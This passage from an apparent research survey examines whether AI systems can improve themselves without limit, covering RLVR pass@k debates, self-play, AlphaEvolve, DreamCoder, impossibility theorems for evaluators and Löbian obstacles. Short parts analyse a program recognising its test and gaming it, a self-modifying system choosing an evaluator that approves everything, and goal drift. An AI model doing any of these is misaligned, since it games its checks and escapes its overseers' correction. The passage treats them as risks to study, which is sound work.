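where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets a score of about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, which have the most to teach, then contribute nothing to the update. A problem with $p = 0.001$ will give a group of eight something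 to learn from only about once in 125 visits.

However, the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it can sometimes solve may change its performance on problems it has never solved. No formula that covers only a single problem can rule this out.

### Longer training and a stricter test

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts, and that it improved most where the base model had been weakest.

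Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested the ProRL model and eight others, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Yang tested whether each trained model was clearly ahead at some small $k$ and clearly behind at a larger one, allowing for chance. At the token limits used in earlier studies, only one of the nine passed, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for testing many models.

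This isn't strong evidence that the curves never cross, because the tests often had little chance of detecting a small difference. Yang estimates that the ProRL test had about a 21% chance of detecting that the trained model fell behind. The length limit also distorted the results, because base models write longer answers and the checker counts unfinished answers as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31% of its attempts, against 12% for its trained version. With the limit raised to 32,000 tokens, the trained version clearly fell behind at large $k$, which it had not done at 8,000.

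Yang then gave four trained models 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with one of the main training sets, and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer:

| Trained model | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Trained minus base at $k = 128$ | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points | Yes |
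| AceReason, 7 billion | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points | No |

So even ProRL's long training did not prevent a loss in competition mathematics, although this does not test its claim about logic puzzles. The larger models show that the loss is not inevitable. In a further experiment, Yang trained four versions of another 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. All four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

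The average differences are small, but the changes on individual problems are large. The base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 competition in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not once. According to Yang, the trained model stopped solving 2% to 3% of the problems that a base model could solve, repeating the same wrong answer to each. Other problems that had been about as hard became several times easier.

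### Gains that the losses hide

A model can learn to solve new problems during training even if the total number it solves falls, because it may also lose the ability to solve others. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same thing when they followed a Qwen2.5-Math model with 7 billion parameters through training. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early on, but the model later lost a greater number of others. (A problem with $p = 0.001$ will survive 256 attempts unsolved 77% of the time, so 256 failures are weak evidence that it was out of reach.)

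Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training that continues after a problem is effectively solved. Once a model gets a problem right in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 is already almost 1. Further updates can barely raise it, but they narrow the range of solutions the model tries. They therefore concentrated on problems with no success in eight attempts. Their learning rule gives every failure a negative reward, even when every attempt in the group fails, so the model becomes less likely to repeat those answers and more likely to try others.

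On a 2025 competition, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. On the larger OlympiadBench, the method raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% but left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%. A better learning rule can apparently prevent most of the decline in pass@256, but there is little evidence that it gives a model abilities far beyond those of its base model.

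Larger gains have come with outside help. Cai and colleagues ran three rounds of training on each of five models. In each round, a teacher from outside the system supplied worked solutions to ten problems that the model could rarely solve and ten that it had never solved, and then reinforcement learning resumed. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also holds that adding new solutions requires something beyond ordinary training, such as distillation, search or tools.

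Tools are the most interesting item on that list because a model that uses them receives new observations. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. A version trained to imitate expert searches solved 73, so imitation doesn't always widen what a model can do.

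The trained model solved five questions that the original model did not, and failed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of ability, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if training made no difference. Their analysis also suggests that training made the model favour the existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer.

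### When more likely amounts to new

When a solution has many steps, making a model more accurate at each step can enable it to solve problems it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.3, and the steps are independent, it solves the problem with probability $0.3^5 \approx 0.0024$. If training on single steps raises 0.3 to 0.7, that probability rises to $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, even though the model has never practised the whole problem.

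One experiment used four artificial systems of algebra, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained only on single operations, then attempted problems with two to five operations. The base models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

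Wang and colleagues count the newly solvable problems as new abilities. Yue and colleagues could reply that in the five-step example the base model would have a 0.91 probability of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so training only made an existing solution more likely. With twenty steps, however, the base model would need about 29 billion attempts on average, too many for anyone to see it succeed in practice, while the trained model would need about 1,250.

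The two sides therefore disagree partly about what "sharpening" means. If it includes making existing steps more reliable, sharpening can produce results that the base model would never have produced in practice. This example doesn't show a model acquiring a step it lacked. If one of the twenty steps has a probability near zero, the model will still almost always fail, even if the other nineteen are perfect.

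### Models that set their own problems

People chose the problems in all the experiments above. In *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 system by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, one model writes its own exercises and then solves them. Each exercise is built from a short program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever of the three is hidden. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the program, so no person has to. The model gets a higher reward for writing exercises that it often fails, but no reward for those that it always solves or always fails.

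This training raised the average scores of Qwen2.5 coding models on outside tests of coding and mathematics. The gains were 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one. The mathematics gains are notable because the models practised only on code. But these scores are for single attempts, so they don't settle the dispute about pass@k.

*R-Zero*, which Chengsong Huang and colleagues published in the same year, uses two copies of a model. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one several times. There is no interpreter, so the solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. The challenger receives the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer.

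The average mathematics score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. Performance eventually fell with further rounds. The smallest model tested peaked after one round and the largest after three.

One probable cause is that the labels got worse. As the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. If a solver gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will win a vote among 101 attempts about 98% of the time, and training will reinforce it. Yang found that models settled on repeated wrong answers even with a reliable checker, and a majority vote would reward them for doing so.

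An interpreter is as reliable on hard programs as on easy ones, but it can only be used for questions about programs. Ren and colleagues draw a parallel with EURISKO's dependence on its user, and think reliable internal evaluation is also an unsolved problem for today's self-improving agents.

### The information argument

There is a general argument that a system cut off from the world can't learn anything about it that it did not already know. Let $W$ be some unknown fact about the world, $X_0$ everything the system starts with, including its evaluator, and $X_t$ its state at a later time $t$. If the system makes no new observations, and any random numbers it uses have nothing to do with $W$, then

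$$I(W; X_t) \le I(W; X_0),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is a standard theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. A closed system could think for a thousand years about yesterday's rainfall in Lima and know no more about it than when it began.

The argument is correct, but it is about stored information, and people mostly want usable results from a problem solver. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so someone who knows the number has all the information about the factors but still has to calculate them. For some 600-digit numbers, nobody could finish that calculation with existing computers. Learning the factors of such a number would be a discovery, even though it would add no information in the theorem's sense. Similarly, the rules of chess determine what perfect play is, but AlphaZero still had a great deal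 to learn from playing itself.

A system can therefore keep producing useful mathematics, programs and strategies without new data, but it needs new data to find out whether a drug works in people, unless the answer already follows from what it knows.

The evaluator's contribution can also be measured in bits. In the earlier example, one attempt in 1,000 is correct, so identifying it narrows the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, or $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. The model lacked those bits in the sense that it couldn't identify the correct attempt itself. If the evaluator is a program inside the closed system, the bits come from computation and give the system as a whole no new information about the world. A laboratory experiment used as the evaluator can add new facts.

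Ten bits is not much for 1,000 attempts. When $p = 0.001$, a single verdict of right or wrong carries about 0.011 bits on average, compared with one bit when $p = 0.5$. A teacher's worked solutions show what to do at every step, which helps explain why so few of them made such a difference for Cai and colleagues.

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind proposes three conditions under which an agent in a closed system could master any ability that an outside observer wants it to have:

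- **Feedback.** The system's own feedback must be informative enough and must agree with what the observer cares about.
- **Coverage.** The system must generate a wide enough range of experience and not keep returning to the same few things.
- **Capacity.** It must have enough memory and computation.

R-Zero's majority vote stops meeting Schaul's condition on feedback as its questions get harder. The narrowing that Yue, Chen and others measured is a failure to meet the condition on coverage. Schaul expects the condition on capacity to be the easiest to meet, since computers keep getting more powerful.

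The conditions are a useful checklist, but they assume much of what is in dispute. We would expect a system to succeed if its feedback stays aligned with the observer and it tries a wide enough range of things. But a closed system has no outside check to detect when its feedback has drifted.

### AlphaEvolve

Mathematics and code suit closed systems because a program can often check the answer. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, relies on such checks. It uses search rather than training, so the parameters of its Gemini language models stay the same. But it can build on its earlier results, so it can find solutions that independent attempts by the same models would not.

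AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices (tables of numbers). The obvious method needs 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that needs seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case in 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and works for complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas. Mathematicians soon published a version that does not need complex numbers. Google DeepMind says that, on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

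By Google's own figures, AlphaEvolve also sped up part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a real feedback loop, since Gemini models powered AlphaEvolve. But ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%, and faster training does not by itself make the next model better at finding savings.

### Two mathematical results from January 2026

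The credibility of a claim that AI has solved an open problem depends heavily on who checked it and what they checked. Two well-documented cases from January 2026 concern questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and collected on a public website.

The first is Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Kevin Barreto operated the systems, and Nat Sothanaphan then wrote out the argument for human readers. The computer's check makes an error in the proof very unlikely, but people had to decide whether the formal statement matched the question Erdős meant, because his wording was unclear.

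Google DeepMind's Tony Feng and colleagues ran a Gemini-based system on about 700 of the problems that the website listed as open. Mathematicians working on the project graded 200 candidate answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed, and only 13 correctly answered the intended question. For eight of those 13, the system had found an existing solution in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new. The grading was careful but not independent of the project.

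Neither case settles the dispute about reinforcement learning, because the companies have not published what the base models could do on these problems with the same number of attempts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the success came from training and how much from search, tools or human guidance. The results do show that a system can solve problems people had not, and this matters more in practice than whether its base model could have solved them too.

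### New solutions and new concepts

These results are new solutions, but none of them clearly introduced a new concept. The proof for problem 728 combines a counting argument with Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century theorem about the digits carried when two numbers are added. AlphaEvolve's multiplication method improves on earlier methods in a format that mathematicians had used for decades. Strassen's discovery was arguably different, because it opened up the study of how few multiplications are possible, which others could build on.

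A new solution is still valuable, and most human mathematicians also work with existing concepts. People sometimes recognise a new concept only years later, when others have found uses for it, so January's proofs may contain one.

There is also reason to expect this kind of training to produce more solutions than concepts. An evaluator that scores each problem separately gives full credit to a long, clumsy proof and no extra credit for a definition that would shorten many later proofs. A system might still invent such a definition if it helped with the current problem, but it has no incentive to look for one that would help only with later problems.

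## Whether a system can improve its own standard of success

Cao and Yang think that difficulty with new concepts, more than a shortage of data or computation, keeps current AI systems from being open-ended. They describe two gaps. The *vocabulary gap* is that systems mostly recombine primitives that people have supplied, and rarely invent new ones and keep them for later use. The *verifier gap* is that systems have no reliable way to tell whether a new primitive is worth keeping.

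To illustrate the first gap, they imagine a model with no exposure to mathematics that sees five apples, then seven chairs, then three people. They say that no current system would form the concept of number, store it and use it on later scenes. Language models have the concept, but they learned it from text by people who already had it, and such text mostly shows concepts in use and seldom shows the moment when somebody needed a new one.

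### When a new primitive is worth having

Almost any new name lets a language express something more briefly, so Cao and Yang set two conditions for a useful primitive $\pi$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the system's current language and $\mathcal{L}'$ the same language with $\pi$ added. $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$ is the length of $\pi$'s definition in $\mathcal{L}$. $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ is the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that the system can find in $\mathcal{L}$ with a search budget $B$, and it is infinite if the system finds none.

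The first condition, *amortised compression*, is that the primitive repays its cost over a family of tasks $F$:

$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f).$$

Suppose defining a primitive takes 30 symbols and shortens the solution to each of ten tasks from 50 symbols to 20. The total falls from 500 symbols to $30 + 10 \times 20 = 230$. With only one such task, the total would stay at $30 + 20 = 50$, so the primitive reduces the total only if at least two such tasks use it.

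The second condition, *feasibility extension*, is that some tasks that were unsolvable within the budget become solvable within it. For example, if the search can reach solutions of up to 60 symbols, a task would qualify if it needs 90 symbols without the primitive and 45 with it.

The two conditions don't work together as written. If even one task was unsolvable before a primitive was added, the right-hand side of the first condition is infinite. A primitive that makes every task solvable then meets that condition, even if its definition is a million symbols long. It makes more sense to check compression only on tasks that the system could solve both before and after the addition.

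The second condition also depends entirely on the budget. In a general-purpose language, a program can include the definition of $\pi$ wherever it is needed, so the new primitive doesn't expand what the language can express, but it does change what a search can reach within that budget.

### DreamCoder's library

Cao and Yang concede that machines already do a bounded version of this, and their main example is a program that writes programs. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe how it repeats three steps:

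1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using the functions in its current library. A neural network suggests which functions to try.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library as new functions.
3. It trains the neural network on the solutions it has found and on random programs that it builds from the library.

The second step needs a rule for which fragments to add. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the rule as minimising

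$$L(\text{Library}) + \sum_i L(\text{Program}_i \mid \text{Library}),$$

which is the same trade-off as amortised compression. Two programs can share an idea without sharing any text, so DreamCoder also considers equivalent ways of writing each program. In one case there were about $10^{14}$ of these, which it stored in a compact form with a million nodes. By comparing them it discovered *map*, a basic tool of modern programming that applies one operation to every item in a list.

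In another experiment, DreamCoder worked through 109 tasks involving lists of numbers and built a library of about 20 functions. After six rounds, it found a sorting program that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The program calls five library functions, and the search took less than ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls when written with only the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than $10^{72}$ years to find it.

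The number of candidates is roughly the number of plausible choices per call, raised to the power of the number of calls. With ten choices, 32 calls give $10^{32}$ candidates. A bigger library might raise the choices to 30, but if it reduces the calls to five, there are only about 24 million candidates. Brute force is a weak baseline, since a search that builds on partial success would also beat it easily. Even so, DreamCoder clearly meets the second condition for a search of this type.

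However, people chose the 109 tasks and the test for solving them, and a fragment that never helped with any of them would not enter the library. Researchers also risk crediting a program with its designers' choices. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, an ancestor of EURISKO, seemed to invent many mathematical concepts by randomly altering small programs. As Cao and Yang recount, Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this success came from the way Lenat had encoded mathematics, which meant that random alterations often produced something meaningful. Cao and Yang therefore want researchers to remove a supposed new primitive and see whether performance suffers.

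### Judging an idea before anyone needs it

The verifier gap can be mild or severe. In the mild form, a standard exists but takes a long time to apply. For example, everyone agrees that a drug should cure patients, but a trial can take years. Meanwhile, a system can use a quick estimate of the eventual result and correct it as real results arrive.

In the severe form, the tasks that would show an idea's value do not exist yet. Concepts such as entropy and the gene mattered because of the theories, experiments and technologies they later made possible, few of which could have been described beforehand. As Cao and Yang point out, these concepts did not win acceptance by raising a score on an existing test. An evaluator built for the old tasks would have missed most of their value. This is the best argument that open-ended systems need evaluators that change.

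Cao and Yang suggest that human science copes with this by letting many people follow their curiosity and finding out later which ideas were useful. They propose that machines similarly store apparently useless primitives for a while and drop those that never shorten solutions or make new tasks solvable.

But that test applies their original two conditions to a growing set of tasks, so their remedy for the severe form depends partly on a fixed criterion and a willingness to wait. Something still has to decide which new tasks count and what would solve them, and a fixed evaluator may really fail at this.

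They use the two gaps to rank systems by autonomy:

| Level | Primitives | Evaluator | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Fixed | None that the system uses to improve its answers | Ordinary language-model assistants |
| L1 | Fixed | Supplied from outside, used in a repeated search | AlphaEvolve |
| L2 | The system learns some, or searches among research ideas, within a supplied domain | Still supplied | DreamCoder, automated research agents |
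| L3 | The system invents them and reuses them across domains | The system builds and revises it | No clear example |

A higher level doesn't imply a greater achievement. AlphaEvolve found new mathematical results, while DreamCoder, one level up, mostly rediscovered what people already knew. L2 is also a mixed group, because a research agent can try many experimental plans without ever adding a lasting concept. Hyperagents don't reach L3 because they kept their evaluation fixed. Cao and Yang call the Red Queen Gödel Machine (Alex Iacob and colleagues, 2026) a partial exception because its evaluators develop alongside its agents.

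### Why no automatic evaluator is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic evaluator, whoever designs it, can approve all genuine improvements and nothing else.

All possible programs are numbered, and each program $p$ has a very simple score $J(p)$, which is 1 if $p$ stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. A program $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q) > J(p)$. The evaluator $V$ is itself a program that always stops. It approves replacing $p$ with $q$ if $V(p,q) = 1$ and refuses if $V(p,q) = 0$. An evaluator is *sound* if it approves only improvements and *complete* if it approves every improvement.

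The proof assumes that some $V$ is both, and derives a contradiction:

1. Let $p$ be a program that stops and outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$.
2. For any program number $e$, let $f(e)$ be the program that computes $V(p,e)$ and then outputs 0 if the verdict was 1, and 1 if the verdict was 0.
3. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, some program $q$ behaves exactly like $f(q)$. So $q$ computes the evaluator's verdict on $q$ itself and outputs the opposite. Because $V$ always stops, $q$ does too.
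4. If $V$ approves $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and $J(q) = 0$. The evaluator has approved something that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If $V$ rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and $J(q) = 1$. The evaluator has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

The assumption fails either way. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. It also covers teams of agents, because a single program can simulate the team. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out any general procedure for deciding non-trivial questions about programs' behaviour. Their proof adds an explicit counterexample, a candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted.

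The task is still impossible if the evaluator can read the generator's code and only has to pick out one improvement whenever the generator proposes any, rather than judge every candidate. Consider a generator whose first proposal is a program $q$ and whose other proposals are all copies of $p$. The program $q$ computes which proposal the evaluator will pick. If the evaluator will pick $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise $q$ outputs 1, and the evaluator has missed the only improvement.

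Randomness doesn't help an evaluator escape the theorem. If an evaluator flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time, another program could run through every possible sequence of flips (ten flips have 1,024), add up the chance of approval, and approve if that chance is at least one half. That program would be deterministic and never wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the evaluator's code may stop an agent from constructing $q$, but $q$ still exists.

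Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not restrict an evaluator that consults a person, because it is no longer simply a program that always stops. This exemption may not hold, because nobody knows whether human judgement is computable. If it is, and the person always reaches a verdict, the theorems apply to the evaluator and the person together. People would still be useful judges because they know things the system doesn't, but they would not be perfect either.

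### Limited budgets and drifting scores

An evaluator can avoid the contradiction if it doesn't have to judge everything a program might ever do. Moser and colleagues limit each candidate's run to $T$ steps, the number of proposals to $B$, and the time for producing each proposal. The evaluator can then try every proposal and will find an improvement, as measured within $T$ steps, if there is one. The program that caused the contradiction no longer does so, because running this whole evaluation inside itself would take more than $T$ steps, and it would score 0.

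The cost is that the measured score can rise while the true score falls. Suppose there are six tasks, and the test counts only answers that arrive within the time limit. Moser and colleagues' construction then gives this series of programs:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
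| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each new program speeds up one task and loses the ability to do another. The evaluator approves every change, without any deception by the programs. With $2k$ tasks, the measured score can rise from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$.

The damage in this example has a limit, which Moser and colleagues don't discuss. A program that solves a task within the time limit can solve that task, so the true score can never be lower than the measured one. If the measured score reached six, the true score would be six as well. This would not hold for a test that counts some failures as successes. Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one, which would expose the lost abilities.

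### Endless progress with an imperfect evaluator

The impossibility theorem concerns evaluators that are both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since an evaluator can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything. A sound evaluator can keep approving improvements, which is what matters for open-endedness.

Suppose a program's score is the number it prints, or 0 if it never stops. The evaluator runs the current program and the candidate, allowing each 1,000 steps for every character of its code. It approves the candidate only if both stop in time and the candidate prints the larger number. The first program prints 1, and the candidates print 2, 3, 4 and so on, each with its number written out in the code. Bigger numbers take longer to print, but they also make the program longer, which raises its step limit. The evaluator can therefore keep approving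 new candidates without end, and every approval is correct.

This evaluator misses many improvements, such as short programs that run for a century before printing something enormous. Missing them doesn't end the series of improvements, because there are always others. A fixed limit on steps would eventually end it, however, since a program can print only so many digits in a million steps. Moser and colleagues note that their recovery result also allows limits that grow, provided the evaluator can compute them first.

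A program that checks formal proofs in arithmetic is more useful than one that prints larger numbers. If its axioms are true, it can keep approving new theorems forever without approving a false one, although by Gödel's theorem it will never approve some true statements. The Gödel machine is similar. Moser and colleagues show that any evaluator that demands proofs in a fixed, sound system misses infinitely many improvements, but it may approve infinitely many others.

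So the theorem limits guarantees of progress rather than progress itself, and Moser and colleagues say that it does not rule out self-improvement. It would matter more in practice if the improvements that an evaluator could not confirm were also the most valuable ones, but the proof does not show that they are.

### Goodhart's law

An evaluator can also measure the wrong thing. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. Moser and colleagues cite a division into four kinds by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Testing software provides examples of each:

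- *Regressional*: the programs with the best test results are partly good and partly lucky.
- *Extremal*: shorter programs are often easier to maintain, but the very shortest are unreadable.
- *Causal*: good programs tend to come with many tests, but adding empty tests does not make a program good.
- *Adversarial*: a program recognises the test and supplies whatever answer will pass.

The regressional kind slows progress without reversing it. Suppose a program's measured quality is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A program that scores four points above average can then be expected to have a true quality two points above average. Choosing the program with the highest score is still the right policy, but the expected gain is half what the score suggests. In the other three kinds, stronger selection can make the results worse.

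If a system that could change its own evaluator chose evaluators by the scores they gave it, it would soon settle on one that approved everything. EURISKO, which could revise the rules by which it judged its own rules, had a version of this problem when some rules received credit they had not earned. A new evaluator therefore has to be tested against something other than the scores it awards. For instance, researchers could compare two automatic judges of drug candidates by how well each had predicted the results of trials that finished later.

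### Trusting a successor's proofs

A system might try to avoid the weaknesses of tests by requiring proof. The essay *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The first agent aims to be sure that all its successors will keep its goals.

Suppose the agent reasons in a formal theory $T$, and its successor will act only when it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent would like to prove, for every statement $X$ of this kind, that if $T$ proves $X$, then $X$ is true. Löb's theorem prevents this. In the form that *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives, it is:

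$$\text{if } T \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}(X) \to X), \text{ then } T \vdash X,$$

where $T \vdash X$ means that $T$ proves $X$, and $\mathrm{Prov}(X)$ is the statement, within $T$, that such a proof exists. So $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of $X$ only if it already proves $X$. If it could do this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

The simplest case is $X = (0 = 1)$. The claim "if $T$ proves that $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$" means that $T$ does not prove $0 = 1$, i.e. that $T$ is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency.

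The *Löbian obstacle* is that an agent cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can approve one with a weaker theory. If the agent has an extra axiom that $T$ is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses only $T$. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it can't trust a copy of itself. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that the theory below it is reliable, can start a line of ten successors before the axioms run out.

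Logicians have found ways round this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes earlier constructions of an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating its successor, and none falls below a set level of deductive strength. It also points out that the problem is easier if the successor may only think, not act. The first agent can then check each proof as it arrives, and checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. The successor can become far better at mathematics while the checker stays the same. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that do not.

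Another way to avoid the obstacle is to accept less than certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. The paper also sketches some first results on when agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties from one version to the next.

Even without Löb's theorem, a proof that a successor will behave well in the world would depend on assumptions about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that such proofs are therefore no more reliable than statistical calculations. Today's self-modifying agents mostly rely on tests rather than proofs, and Löb's theorem does not prevent their successors from being better.

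### Whether goals must be revisable

The evaluator discussed so far measures progress towards a goal. Replacing a poor measure with a better one is easier to justify than replacing the goal, because the goal provides a standard for comparing measures. Hegelich and colleagues argue that open-ended intelligence requires changes to the goal as well.

Their argument starts from the idea that a purpose determines what counts as relevant. For a purpose $\phi$, let $D_\phi$ be the set of signals that matter to it, and let $P_\phi(E)$ be the best performance that the system can reach with experience $E$. If more experience never hurts, and performance has an upper bound, there is a ceiling:

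$$P^*_\phi = \sup\{P_\phi(E) : E \subseteq D_\phi\} < \infty.$$

More computation cannot raise a system's standard of success, so the system must eventually adopt a new purpose that makes other signals relevant. Hegelich and colleagues borrow the example of monkeys that are physically able to make fire by friction but cannot see why it would be worth doing.

The argument depends on the goal having an upper bound, and many goals don't have one. There is no largest number of theorems to prove. Even a bounded score can improve forever, as in the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. A system may also level off far below its ceiling because its experience leaves out something useful, in which case it needs wider experience rather than a different goal. Fire would serve the monkeys' existing goals by providing warmth and protection, but they don't know what it can do for them. A system with a fixed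 final goal can still adopt many new intermediate goals, like the imagined pebble collector that ends up running a company.

The case for revising final goals is stronger when the original goal is bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an agent, human or artificial, may not fully understand its own goals when it builds a successor. If designers specify a goal they didn't quite mean, a system that can never reconsider it will get better at pursuing the wrong goal. This is a reason to let goals change under some kind of correction, but it doesn't show that fixed goals make improvement stop.

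The usual objection to letting a system revise its goals is that the system then needs a further standard for comparing new goals with old ones. If that standard is fixed, it looks like the system's real goal. If the system can revise the standard too, the result is a regress like the one Jaeger describes for search spaces.

Hegelich and colleagues partly concede this. They say that if new purposes are only combinations of old ones, the same limit applies one level up. For example, three basic purposes divide all signals into at most eight groups, based on which purposes each signal is relevant to. New combinations can therefore widen the system's interests at most eight times.

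They propose that the system should also extend its own language, which by Gödel's theorem will always contain questions it can't settle. When the system exhausts its purposes, a built-in directive requires it to construct new ones. This produces an endless series of changes, which they accept need not amount to progress. The directive itself is a fixed standard at the top of the system.

They also prove a limit on any system with a fixed design and a fixed starting point. Anyone who knows the design, the starting point and the number of steps can reproduce the system's whole history, so the history contains very little information, as measured by the length of its shortest description. If the design and starting point take 1,000 bits to describe, the system can't keep adding one bit of new information per stage for much more than about 1,000 stages. This limit applies to their own proposal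 too, unless new information comes from outside. But as with the data-processing inequality, a limit on information doesn't show that a closed system must stop finding useful results.

The regress does not rule out deep changes of goal either. A system could have three standards, A, B and C, and a rule that it may replace any one of them if the other two approve. If it replaced A, then B, then C, none of the original standards would be left, yet two existing standards would have approved each change. People seem to revise their values in a similar way, judging some by others that they hold steady for the time being.

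The voting rule stayed fixed throughout, so this system never left its frame entirely. But the rule does little to determine where the system will end up. The original three standards might have rejected the final three, just as a chain of approved updates can lower the true score. Cao and Yang list this kind of drift, along with gaming of the provisional measures, among the dangers of evaluators that revise themselves. They want human oversight and limits on self-modification built in from the start. Those limits would be parts of the frame that the system was not allowed to change.

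## What the laboratories' improvement loops show and what follows for catastrophic risk

Hyperagents and similar self-modifying agents can rewrite the code around a language model, but the model itself stays the same. Researchers at AI companies use each model to help build the next, so the model, which seemed to hold the experimental systems back, improves with each round. But people still take part in every round and set much of the frame.

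### How a model helps build its successor

One round of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Managers and researchers decide what the next model should do better and how much computing power to spend on it.
2. Researchers and AI agents write code, produce training data, and design and run experiments.
3. Tests show which changes help, and researchers choose the ones to use.
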